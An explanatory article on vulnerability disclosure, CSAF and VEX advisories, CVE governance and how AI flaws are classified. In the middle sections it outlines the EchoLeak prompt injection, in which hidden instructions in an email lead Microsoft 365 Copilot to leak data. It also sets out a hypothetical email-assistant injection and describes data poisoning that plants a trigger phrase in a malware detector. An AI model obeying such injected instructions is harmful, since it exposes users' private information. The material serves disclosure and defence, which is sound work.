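# Omar Santos on vulnerability disclosure, security advisories and incident response for AI systems

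## Who is Omar Santos, and how are software flaws normally disclosed?

Omar Santos is a Distinguished Engineer at Cisco, the American networking equipment maker, and works on how suppliers handle security flaws in their products. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in software that lets an attacker do something the software's owner never permitted, such as read private files or take over the machine. Almost every large program has some, and outsiders find many of them. The usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder privately reports the flaw to those who can fix it, and the details are published once a fix or workaround is ready. In more than 25 years at Cisco, Santos has worked on this practice and on the data formats used to share its results. He now helps lead an industry effort to secure AI systems.

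Santos directs AI security research, vulnerability research and coordinated disclosure across Cisco's Security & Trust organisation, according to Duke University's short profile *Omar Santos*. Cisco's product security incident response team (PSIRT), which receives, investigates and discloses flaws in Cisco's products, works in the same area. Outside Cisco, Santos chairs the committee behind the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard for security advisories that software can read. Santos also co-chairs the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which publishes guidance on securing AI systems, including what to do after an attack, and founded and co-chairs OpenEoX, a project that develops a format for end-of-support dates. All three projects belong to OASIS, a standards consortium.

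Santos has probably left two other posts, though the biographies disagree. Cisco's author page lists Santos as a board member of OASIS and co-chair of the PSIRT group at FIRST, the international association of incident response teams. Santos's own GitHub profile, as of June 2026, describes both roles in the past tense, and Duke University mentions only leadership roles that Santos "has held" at the two bodies. Santos's own account is the better guide because Cisco's page is undated.

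### From private report to public advisory

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher discovers that a malformed image crashes a company's video-conferencing server, and that a carefully built one makes the server run an attacker's code. Posting this online would help attackers exploit the flaw before any customer could defend against it, but if the researcher tells no one, the flaw will remain for the next person to find.

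So the researcher sends the supplier's PSIRT the image and the steps to reproduce the crash. This only works if the supplier has an address for such reports and somebody reading them, and too few suppliers have both. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), together with the National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the UK and the Netherlands, issued guidance on setting up disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

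The next step is triage. The PSIRT's engineers reproduce the crash, work out which products and versions have the flaw, and judge how bad it is, usually with a standard score from 0 to 10. In this case, they find the fault in an open-source image library that hundreds of other products also contain, not in the supplier's own code. The PSIRT therefore has to bring in the library's maintainers, and the maintainers (or a neutral coordinating body) may have to warn other suppliers, without the news leaking. FIRST's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* (2020) sets out what the association considers best practice for these teams, and Santos has written an article outlining the framework.

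The many parties discussing a flaw need a shared name for it. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, run by the non-profit MITRE Corporation and sponsored by CISA, gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. CERT-EU's *CVE* explains that MITRE leaves most of the numbering to a network of CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), many of them suppliers that number flaws in their own products. Cisco's PSIRT was one of the first CNAs. According to MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program*, suppliers and finders can also request a number directly from MITRE, the numbering authority of last resort. A numbering authority reserves a number while the flaw is still private and fills in the public record later. Sometimes an advisory appears before the record is filled in, so readers who look up the number find no details.

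Each flaw should get its own number, but some authorities assign one number to several flaws, making it hard to tell which one a patch fixes or an attacker is using. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September record a plan to change this rule from a "should" to a "must", with penalties up to removal from the programme.

Meanwhile, the maintainers repair the library, and the supplier's developers build the repaired version into the server and test it. The PSIRT and the researcher agree on a date. On that day, the supplier releases the update and publishes a security advisory, a notice of which products the flaw affects, how serious it is and what to do. The numbering authority publishes the CVE record the same day. If attackers start using the flaw before then, the supplier may publish early with only a workaround. Customers then have to notice the advisory, work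 out whether they run the product and install the update.

### Advisories that software can read

The volume of reports makes that last step difficult. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reported more than 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, or about 260 a day. In a 2019 post, Santos attributed the long rise in reports partly to the growing number of products, software packages and connected devices. AI has since made flaws much easier to find. At a panel that Cybersecurity Dive (2026) covered, Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, said that reports there had risen 224% from one 90-day period to the next. An administrator with products from fifty suppliers cannot read fifty web pages with different layouts every morning and compare them with an inventory by hand.

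CSAF's answer is to publish the advisory as structured data, in a JSON file with three main parts:

- `document` is about the advisory itself: its title, its publisher, its tracking number, its version and the history of its revisions.
- `product_tree` names the products, usually as branches running from supplier to product to version. It can also record that one product is a component of another, and give identifiers that a program can match against an inventory.
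- `vulnerabilities` lists the flaws, each normally with its CVE identifier, and connects each one to entries in the product tree: which versions have it, which have the fix, how severe it is and what the customer should do.

The division lets a supplier describe each product once and then refer to it by a short label. It also gives the supplier a place to put a machine-readable identifier for the software. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, quoted Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, as saying that "a huge and growing percentage" of new CVE records contain no such identifier. Without one, a program cannot reliably match the record to software its owner has installed.

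Sometimes the most useful thing a supplier can publish is that there is nothing to do. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a statement of whether a known flaw affects a particular product, and CSAF has a profile, a set of extra rules, for writing one. Energy Central's *Cisco’s important VEX announcement*, a commentator's post, explains that the profile cuts CSAF's longer list of product statuses down to four. "Affected" means that an attacker can exploit the flaw in this product, and the supplier has to add what the customer should do about it. "Fixed" means that this version contains the repair. "Under investigation" means that the supplier does not know yet. The fourth, "not affected", needs a reason, either in free text or as one of five standard justifications:

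- `component_not_present`: the product does not contain the flawed component.
- `vulnerable_code_not_present`: it contains the component, but without the flawed part.
- `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path`: the flawed code is there, but the product never runs it.
- `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary`: the product runs the code, but an attacker cannot feed it the input that triggers the flaw.
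- `inline_mitigations_already_exist`: protections built into the product block the attack.

Suppose the supplier of the conferencing server also sells a door-entry controller that contains the same image library. The controller uses the library to save badge photographs and never to open them, and the flaw is in the code that opens images. The core of the VEX statement, with an invented CVE number and the other required fields left out, would look like this:

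```json
{
  "vulnerabilities": [
    {
      "cve": "CVE-2026-00000",
      "product_status": {
        "known_not_affected": ["door-controller-4.2"]
      },
      "flags": [
        {
          "label": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
          "product_ids": ["door-controller-4.2"]
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

A customer's scanner may well have raised an alarm, because the library appears in the controller's software bill of materials (SBOM), the list of components in a piece of software. With this file, the scanner can close the alarm without anyone phoning the supplier. The customer still has to trust the supplier's claim. Anyone with a copy of the software can check whether a component is present, but the claim that the controller "never runs it" depends on the supplier's engineers having traced every route through the program. The claim also applies only to version 4.2.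 If version 4.3 starts opening photographs, the supplier has to issue a new statement.

CSAF grew out of the Common Vulnerability Reporting Framework, an older format that an industry consortium called ICASI developed and handed to OASIS. In a post on version 1.2 of that format, Cisco described the committee's purpose as standardising "structured machine-readable" advisories. CSAF 2.0 became an OASIS standard on 18 November 2022, with 22 votes in favour and none against (OASIS, 2022). ISO and IEC then adopted it as ISO/IEC 20153:2025. The first edition is dated February 2025, and OASIS (2025) announced the approval that May.

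Version 2.1 is still a draft. Santos presented it at VulnCon 2025, a conference on vulnerability management, in a talk that also covered OpenEoX. Conference Intel's *What's New in CSAF and OpenEoX*, a machine-written summary, describes the talk's theme as the move from documents for human readers to data that machines can consume in full. The committee released a first draft of 2.1 in May 2025 and a second on 25 February 2026, and OASIS (2026) took public comments on the second until 7 April. The draft does not seem to have advanced to a later stage since.

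Advisories also depend on the supplier still issuing fixes. Once support ends, new flaws in a product may get no update and perhaps no notice either, so a lack of advisories doesn't mean the product is safe. OpenEoX is meant to close that gap. Harband and Roguski (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management*, list the four dates it defines: general availability, end of sales, end of security support and end of life. The end of security support matters most for security, since a supplier can keep offering other help for years after it stops writing patches. In a statement that OASIS published, Santos called it crucial that users know how long their software, including open-source code, will be supported, and said that a common framework makes these dates easier to manage and share. The format was still in development in April 2026.

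### Who should run CVE?

CSAF files, VEX statements and customers' scanners all rely on CVE identifiers, and in April 2025 the supply of identifiers nearly stopped. MITRE disclosed that its government contract to run the CVE programme was about to expire with no renewal in place. A day before the deadline, CISA exercised an 11-month option in the $57.8 million contract, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*. By then, some long-serving members of the CVE Board had announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme. In their launch statement, quoted in Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025), they called the foundation a step towards "eliminating a single point of failure".

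Cisco published *The Need for a Strong CVE Program* on its blog on 16 April 2025, while this was happening. A reader's comment thanks "Omar" for the post, so Santos very probably wrote it, but it is in Cisco's voice and the position is the company's. The argument is mostly about open source. Cisco warns that without CVE as a reference point, security issues in open-source projects "would become fragmented", reports would be inconsistent and patches would come later. A large supplier can track flaws under its own numbers, and Cisco points out that its PSIRT is older than CVE and does not depend on it alone. But a library used in hundreds of products, like the image library, has no single supplier to name its flaws, so its users could easily end up with several names for one flaw, or one name for several. Cisco applauds CISA for extending the contract and welcomes the CVE Foundation as "important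 progress" because it removes a central dependency. Santos does not seem to have argued the governance question separately under their own name.

CISA wants to keep the programme. Nick Andersen, then its executive assistant director for cybersecurity, makes its case in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, arguing that "there is no national cyber defense without a reliable, government-led system" for identifying vulnerabilities. In his view, private stewards have conflicts of interest and would put shareholder value ahead of national security. According to a CISA document quoted by The Record, they might also minimise disclosure to avoid economic or reputational harm.

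The worry about conflicts of interest is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument against the CVE Foundation than Andersen suggests. The foundation is a non-profit with no shareholders, though companies that fund it could still pressure it. The conflict also already exists under CISA's sponsorship, since suppliers that are numbering authorities decide how to record flaws in their own products. The government does bring money and a public duty, but the events of April 2025 showed that its funding can fail too.

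The CVE programme looks safer for now. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and that the programme appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said the foundation was reconsidering its plans: "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" Control of the programme has changed much less than its funding. The board has no access to the contract, and MITRE has the final say over operations. Katie Noble, a board member who runs Intel's PSIRT, told the panel covered by Cybersecurity Dive that the funding still came solely from the US government and that the board had learned it was "simply an advisory panel".

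Some of the fragmentation that Cisco feared has happened even though CVE has not shut down. The European Union and a second international coalition have each launched their own numbering system. Noble and the other panellists thought the three systems could work together if someone translated between them.

In September 2026 CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era" of more complete and consistent CVE records, and restated its commitment to leading the programme. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck told Starks that the plan was more the basis for a framework than a framework, and that many of the measures of success it suggests could be published today. Congress may settle who runs the CVE programme. In June, DiMolfetta reported on a proposal to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*,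 2026). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026). It is unclear whether the amendment has passed.

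## What counts as a security vulnerability in an AI system?

When a PSIRT receives a report about an AI product, it has to decide whether the problem is a security vulnerability. If it is, the team triages and fixes the flaw and publishes an advisory, and the flaw often gets a CVE number. If not, the team sends the report to another department or takes no further action. AI models misbehave in many ways that involve no attacker, so the decision is harder than for ordinary software.

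Cisco's *Defining Artificial Intelligence Security Vulnerabilities*, a short web page last updated in March 2024, defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in an AI model, or in related software or hardware code, that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. These are the traditional properties of computer security. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, integrity means that the system and its data are accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. Apart from its mention of AI models, the definition would fit any software.

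Cisco's PSIRT takes reports of security flaws in the company's AI products under the same policy as every other vulnerability. Reports of bias or discriminatory behaviour go to Cisco as ethics concerns, by web form or email, and reports of privacy problems or leaked personal data go through a separate privacy form. If an attacker can make a chatbot reveal customers' names, that is both a confidentiality flaw and a leak of personal data, and Cisco does not explain which channel takes precedence. The PSIRT seems the better choice, because an attacker may already be using the flaw.

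The page names no author, so the definition is Cisco's. Santos does not seem to have published a separate one. In the Cisco blog post *The Domains and Organizational Functions of AI Security*, Santos describes the confusion over the phrase "AI security". A board that asks for the company's AI security strategy might mean protecting models from attack, using AI to catch intruders, stopping employees from giving company data to outside AI services, or keeping a chatbot's output harmless. Santos warns that people who mean different things by the phrase end up comparing the wrong products and leaving gaps in their defences.

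The post introduces a paper that Santos wrote with two Cisco executives, Jason Lish and Larry Lidz. They divide the subject into five domains: Securing AI, AI for Security, AI Governance, AI Safety and Responsible AI. According to Santos, each involves different threats and controls, and usually a different owner within the company. The paper builds on a Cisco framework that also separates security from safety. In Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security*, security includes protecting AI systems from unauthorised use and loss of integrity, while safety includes making them behave fairly and ethically. Cisco's reporting channels match this split, since the PSIRT does not handle bias. The post doesn't sort individual flaws into domains, and one reader asked in the comments where preventing prompt injection belongs. It fits best under "Securing AI", since prompt injection is an attack on an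 AI system.

### Applying the definition to five cases

**Remote code execution in model-serving software.** This software loads a model and passes users' requests to it. Some model files can contain code that runs when they are loaded, so an attacker who gets a company to load a doctored file can take over the machine. This is plainly a vulnerability, and a conventional one. In October 2025, an AI working group presented the CVE Program's board with a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, and such bugs are one of its two main subjects. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves.

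The playbook's other main subject is prompt injection, in which an AI system treats an attacker's text as instructions. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data, shows how a prompt injection can meet the definition of a vulnerability. Copilot answers questions by retrieving relevant-looking passages from the user's emails and files and giving them to a language model along with the question. The model cannot reliably tell the user's request from a sentence in an email that is worded like a request. Cisco describes the general problem in networking terms, saying that AI systems usually do not have separate channels for commands and data.

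In outline, the attack went like this:

1. An outsider sends the victim an email containing hidden instructions.
2. Copilot retrieves the email while it is working on an answer.
3. The model follows the instructions and exposes information from the victim's Microsoft 365 services.

The victim never has to click on anything, hence the title of TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

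Microsoft's CVE record for EchoLeak, which GCVE (2025) reproduces in full, confirms the main facts. Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June. It describes the flaw in one sentence, as "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, so EchoLeak is a vulnerability on either score. Both rated the harm to confidentiality as high and agreed that the attacker needs no account and no help from the user. Microsoft also counted a small harm to integrity and judged that the attack reaches beyond the flawed component.

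EchoLeak's vulnerability type was less obvious. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion catalogue to CVE, lists types of weakness. In August 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute, listed EchoLeak as ordinary command injection. Microsoft's record now uses a broader category covering all injection flaws. Neither is the type created for prompt injection, CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. Under the guidance for that type, another may fit better when the malicious text comes from a third party, as it did here. Microsoft's choice is therefore defensible, but anyone who searches CVE records by the prompt-injection type will miss EchoLeak.

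An attacker can poison a model by tampering with its training data. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, class this as an attack on integrity, or on availability if the model becomes too poor to use. The vulnerability can be in the model itself or in whatever let the attacker reach the training data. If an attacker has trained a malware detector to approve any file that contains a certain phrase, anyone who knows the phrase can exploit the detector, so the model is vulnerable and its users need a warning. If the poisoning only makes the detector less accurate overall, there may be nothing left in it to exploit. The bad model is then the damage caused by the vulnerability that exposed the training data.

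Suppose a user jailbreaks a model to get text its supplier forbids, such as instructions for a weapon. Nobody else's data leaks and the service keeps running, so the case for calling this a vulnerability is that the user compromised the system's integrity by defeating the supplier's protections. Cisco's definition can be read that way, but this stretches the word "integrity" a long way. If it includes every rule a supplier wants its model to follow, almost any bad answer becomes a security flaw. It makes more sense to count a jailbreak as a vulnerability only when it gives the user access they should not have, such as to another customer's files, and to treat dangerous text as a safety problem.

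A model that ranks women's job applications below men's can do serious harm with no attacker involved. Such bias doesn't meet the "exploitable" part of the definition, and Cisco would send the report to its ethics channel. But if someone poisoned the training data to produce the bias, the same output is evidence of a security flaw. The person reporting it sees only the output and usually can't tell whether the training data was poisoned, so the ethics team needs a way to pass such reports to the PSIRT.

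### What AI suppliers accept

Other companies define vulnerabilities in much the same way. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025, revised January 2026), Piao, Li and Woods studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. They took the vendors from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms (where companies pay outsiders for finding flaws) and through search engines. They found a policy or security contact for 168 vendors, while the other 96 (36%) had no public channel, not even an email address. Across all the vendors, 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws, though the share was 48% among companies that provide models.

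Piao and colleagues then counted how often those 48 policies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw. These are some of the results:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
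| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they show fairly clearly that vendors accept reports describing what an attacker gains and often refuse reports about what a model writes. Eight vendors excluded flaws with no demonstrable impact, and seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because preventing every one may be infeasible. The first reason follows from the ordinary definition of a vulnerability, but the second doesn't, because a flaw that nobody can repair is still a flaw, and customers may need the warning all the more. Infeasibility is a reason not to pay bounties for jailbreaks, which is a separate question from whether they are vulnerabilities.

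Piao and colleagues classify 46 vendors as "proactive", 115 as "silent" and 103 as "restrictive". The last label is a little unfair, since 96 of the 103 have no reporting channel and only seven refuse AI reports outright. Silent vendors may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, does not mention AI flaws in its policy but has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. A researcher who finds a similar flaw in another silent vendor's product has to report it to learn whether the vendor will accept it.

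The bodies that assign CVE numbers have also struggled with the boundary. At a workshop in October, the CVE Program (2024) presented revised rules that treat AI like any other technology. Three months later, the CVE Program (2025) recorded that a survey of its AI working group on which cases deserve a number had produced "surprisingly mixed results". In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck gave a CVE number to a medium-severity prompt injection that reveals a chat assistant's hidden instructions, although some of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied exclude that kind of report.

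### How many CVEs concern AI?

Very few CVEs concern AI, and most of those describe conventional software flaws. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) classified about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 using AI agents, with one proposing a category and another criticising the choice. Roughly 2,000 concerned AI. About 1.05% of all the CVEs were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, the software developers use to build AI products, and another 0.52% were adversarial attacks on AI, a category that includes poisoning. The larger share of supply-chain flaws fits the CVE working group's remark that most issues lie outside the model.

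The adversarial share probably understates the problem. An automated classifier has little to work with when a record is as short as EchoLeak's, and Maugeri calls for more detailed write-ups. Jailbreaks rarely get into the CVE list if suppliers don't consider them vulnerabilities. The total also depends heavily on what counts as "AI-related". *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025 alone, 34.6% more than the year before. That is about 4.4% of the year's 48,171 CVEs, a total given in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Trend Micro's figures for 2024 and 2025 together far exceed Maugeri's total for the whole period, so Trend Micro must be using broader criteria.

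Bieringer and colleagues argue that adapting existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail", and want an independent body to oversee separate reporting. One of their reasons is that companies keep their models and training data confidential, so outsiders often cannot reproduce a flaw. Another is that the same attack tends to work on many different models, which makes it unclear who is responsible for the flaw.

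The ownership problem applies to jailbreaks, but EchoLeak shows that it doesn't apply to every attack on AI. Language models in general tend to follow instructions in the text they read. However, Microsoft's product allowed a stranger's email and the user's private files into the same prompt, and Microsoft could fix that. By mid-November 2026, only 29 CVE records cited the weakness type for prompt injection, but that is enough to make "doomed" too strong a word.

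### A separate process for other flaws

None of this covers bias and other harms that involve no attacker. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a process for disclosing such problems, modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). They define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design", so a flaw need not be exploitable.

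Under their proposal, whether something counts as a flaw depends instead on what the supplier has promised. The supplier publishes an extended model card, which states what the system is for and its known limits. A user who thinks the system doesn't match the card submits sample inputs and the outputs they produced, and the supplier decides from the samples whether the system violates the card. If the supplier rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the supplier won't show the user. After the supplier accepts a flaw, software re-runs the samples on later versions to check that the flaw hasn't come back.

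The panel exists partly because these reports are hard to judge. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so the supplier learns very little from one missed email, but a reliable method of getting past the filter is worth reporting. Similarly, a single picture of a male surgeon doesn't prove that an image generator is biased. But if the card includes a promise to show each profession at US demographic rates, a large, fairly chosen sample could prove the promise false. Cattell and colleagues planned to test the process at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference in 2024, with statistically valid reports and independent adjudicators.

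The best reply from the security side is that a vulnerability should be defined by the result of an attack, not by the technology. Piao and colleagues set out this view without fully adopting it. If a flaw leaks sensitive data, the supplier should fix it whether the attacker used a malicious database query or a malicious prompt. On this view, AI differs from earlier software because people expect the product to prevent harm, whereas nobody blames a spell-checker for correcting the grammar of an abusive letter. Workload is also a concern. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, people who process vulnerability reports described the current demands as difficult to sustain. They were talking about the large number of flaws that AI tools find, but a PSIRT that also had to judge bias claims would have even less time for urgent attacks, and would need statisticians.

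This reply is a good argument for keeping the definition of a vulnerability narrow, but a much weaker one against a separate process for everything else. The spell-checker comparison is weak because a spell-checker only corrects what someone else wrote, while a chatbot writes the abusive letter itself. The chatbot's supplier may also have advertised that it won't write such letters.

The proposal's main weakness is that suppliers write their own model cards, so a company that promises nothing has almost no flaws to report. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a card declaring that a model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. Under Cisco's definition, by contrast, a prompt injection that leaks data is a vulnerability whatever the supplier wrote beforehand. Cattell and colleagues suggest bringing a use within scope once it becomes common, even if the card left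 it out. That would help, but someone would still have to decide how common a use must be, because they don't set a threshold.

So security flaws are better handled through the existing process, and the proposal is most useful for reports that the existing process doesn't cover. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to the vendors in their study, though the incident database relies on news coverage and probably over-represents these problems. Only 5% of vendors accept them as vulnerabilities. Cisco does give people a way to report bias, but the channel it describes is a form and an email address, with no publication date, public identifier or right of appeal.

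## Can CSAF and VEX describe a flaw in an AI system?

Once a PSIRT accepts that an AI product has a vulnerability, it has to tell customers which versions are affected and what to do about it. CSAF and VEX work well for flaws in the conventional software around a model, but poorly for flaws in the model's own behaviour, because the supplier often can't say which version has the flaw or whether a fix has worked.

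In 2026 Santos co-wrote three papers on describing AI systems and their vulnerabilities in machine-readable form. Petar Radanliev of the University of Oxford is the lead author of all three, and Carsten Maple and Kayvan Atefi are the other co-authors.

### What an AIBOM records

The papers start with ordinary software, where a customer who compares an SBOM with the CVE list usually finds many matches, most of them harmless. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that attackers cannot exploit about 95% of the vulnerabilities in the components an SBOM lists. VEX statements could identify the harmless matches, but some suppliers still write their advisories in a text editor.

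AI systems add parts that an SBOM leaves out. It may list the library that runs a model, but not the model, its training data, the prompts or the tools the model can use. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds them. In January 2026, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, in *Operationalising artificial intelligence bills of materials for verifiable AI provenance*, proposed one as an extension of CycloneDX, a common SBOM format. Its new fields include:

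- `modelReference`: a hash of the model file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
- `trainingDataSource`: the datasets behind the model and the conditions of access to them.
- `inferenceContext`: how the model runs, such as its numerical precision and the type of processor.
- `treContainerHash`: a fingerprint of the container, the packaged software environment in which the job ran.
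- `outputDigest`: a fingerprint of the results.

The group designed these fields for secure research environments that hold sensitive data, such as health records. They tested the scheme on a program that predicts cancer outcomes, which is much simpler than a chatbot with tools, and reported 96.2% precision in matching components to known vulnerabilities.

An AIBOM only lists components, and a listed component may never run. The second paper therefore adds software agents that monitor the running system and write VEX statements. These agents follow fixed policies and do not learn.

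### From a running system to a VEX statement

The fullest version of the method is in Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, in *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, published in May 2026. It covers AI agents, systems in which a model can call tools such as a database or a web service. "Execution-bound" means that the advisory depends on what the system did when it ran. The method has six steps:

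1. Before the run, software records the SBOM and AIBOM, including the fingerprints of the model and containers, the exact revision of each prompt template and the address of each tool. It also records security policies, such as limits on network access, and signs the whole record so that any later change is visible.
2. During the run, a monitoring program beside the AI system logs system calls, loaded libraries, outgoing connections, tool calls and changes of privilege.
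3. The software matches the listed components against public vulnerability databases.
4. It decides whether each matched vulnerability is exploitable in this system.
5. It writes and signs a CSAF 2.0 file with the CVE number, the component's fingerprint, the VEX status and a reference to the evidence.
6. It runs the system again from the signed record and checks that the new advisory matches the old one.

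The rule in the fourth step is a conjunction:

**Affected = Present AND Activated AND Feasible**

A vulnerability is present if the SBOM or AIBOM lists the vulnerable component. It is activated if the system used the component during the run, and feasible if the security policies do not block the attack. If any of these three conditions is false, the status is "not affected". A patched component counts as "fixed".

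In the paper's example, a tool connector contains a vulnerable library for web requests, and the attack requires an outgoing connection. The same library in the same product is "not affected" if a network policy blocks such connections, but "affected" if the tool is active and the monitor detects outgoing requests.

Two customers with the same version can therefore get opposite answers. This helps the customers but is awkward for the supplier, who normally issues one VEX statement per version and doesn't know each customer's network rules. The supplier also can't use the standard justification for existing protections, because it covers protections built into the product, not a rule the customer added. Whoever runs the system is better placed to write an execution-bound statement.

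### Testing the method

Radanliev and colleagues tested the method on about 10,000 component entries, which matched 3,842 different CVEs. Of the entries, 62% came from real containers and public SBOM collections, and the rest were synthetic. The main baseline was static matching, which flags a vulnerability whenever the affected component is present. Two other baselines ranked vulnerabilities by severity score or by EPSS, FIRST's estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw.

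| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS ranking only | not given | not given | 0.69 |
| Severity score of 7.0 or more | not given | not given | 0.74 |
| Static matching | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Execution-bound method | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of affected cases that the method caught, and F1 combines the two. Monitoring increased running time by 8.4% on average. The AIBOM and the monitoring changed the answer in 31% of the AI-specific cases, for example because no active prompt led to the vulnerable code.

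The group had no independently checked answers, so they labelled the test cases with their own rule and measured how well machine-learning classifiers reproduced the labels. A precision of 0.96 therefore means close agreement with the rule, and none of these scores show that the method correctly identifies what attackers can exploit. Static matching ignores activation and policy, so it was bound to do worse against labels that depend on both. The paper acknowledges this and presents the results as evidence of feasibility.

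Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. For every 1,000 affected cases, the table implies about 359 false alarms from static matching and 38 from the new method. That is a drop of 89%, but the paper reports 37% to 42%. It also gives the same precision, recall and F1 scores for what seems to be a different experiment, with language models tuned on 2,000 SBOM entries. The exact figures deserve little weight until someone outside the group repeats the tests.

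A more practical worry is missing evidence. When the group deleted 10% to 30% of the monitoring data, the rule tended to return "not affected", which the paper calls a "reliable safety floor". Erring in this direction is dangerous for customers, who may be told there is nothing to do because a log was lost. The method doesn't use "under investigation", the VEX status for such cases. Code that stayed idle during one run may also execute later, when an attacker chooses the input. A policy that blocks the attack is much better evidence, since it applies to every run until someone changes it.

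The group replayed 100 advisories and got identical results each time. An auditor would value that consistency, but it doesn't show that the results are correct. The tests did not include production systems, and the paper leaves attacks through prompts to future work.

### A serving library with a known flaw

Suppose a company sells a document-search assistant that customers install on their own servers. (This example and the next are invented.) A researcher finds that the assistant's open-source serving library runs code hidden in model files that use an older format, and the flaw gets a CVE number.

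Version 2.0 of the assistant lets customers load their own models, including old ones, so it is affected. Version 2.1 contains the repaired library. A "Lite" edition loads only its built-in model, in a newer format, and never calls the flawed code. The core of the CSAF entry would be:

```json
{
  "cve": "CVE-2026-00001",
  "product_status": {
    "known_affected": ["assistant-2.0"],
    "fixed": ["assistant-2.1"],
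    "known_not_affected": ["assistant-lite-2.0"]
  },
  "remediations": [
    {
      "category": "vendor_fix",
      "details": "Update to version 2.1.",
      "product_ids": ["assistant-2.0"]
    }
  ],
  "flags": [
    {
      "label": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
      "product_ids": ["assistant-lite-2.0"]
    }
  ]
}
```

VEX works as designed here, whether or not the product is an AI system. Suppliers routinely state whether flaws in other shared components affect their products. In October, Cisco (2026) published an advisory on four high-severity flaws in Node.js, software that many products use to run JavaScript, and said its review had found that products not listed in the advisory were unaffected. A VEX file can record the same information for each product in a form that a scanner can use.

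### A hosted model open to prompt injection

Now suppose a supplier runs an email assistant on its own servers, and customers connect to it under the name `mail-assistant`. A researcher sends an email with hidden instructions, and in 12 of 200 attempts the assistant forwards the user's private messages to a stranger. The supplier accepts this as a vulnerability because it leaks data. The CVE number is no obstacle, since EchoLeak got one, but the other fields are harder to fill:

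| The advisory needs | Serving library | Hosted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A version | 2.0 | Whatever is behind `mail-assistant` that day |
| A status | Affected | Affected, in 6% of attempts when tested |
| A fix | Install 2.1 | A change on the supplier's servers |
| A way for customers to check | Compare version numbers | None, unless the supplier reports a build number |

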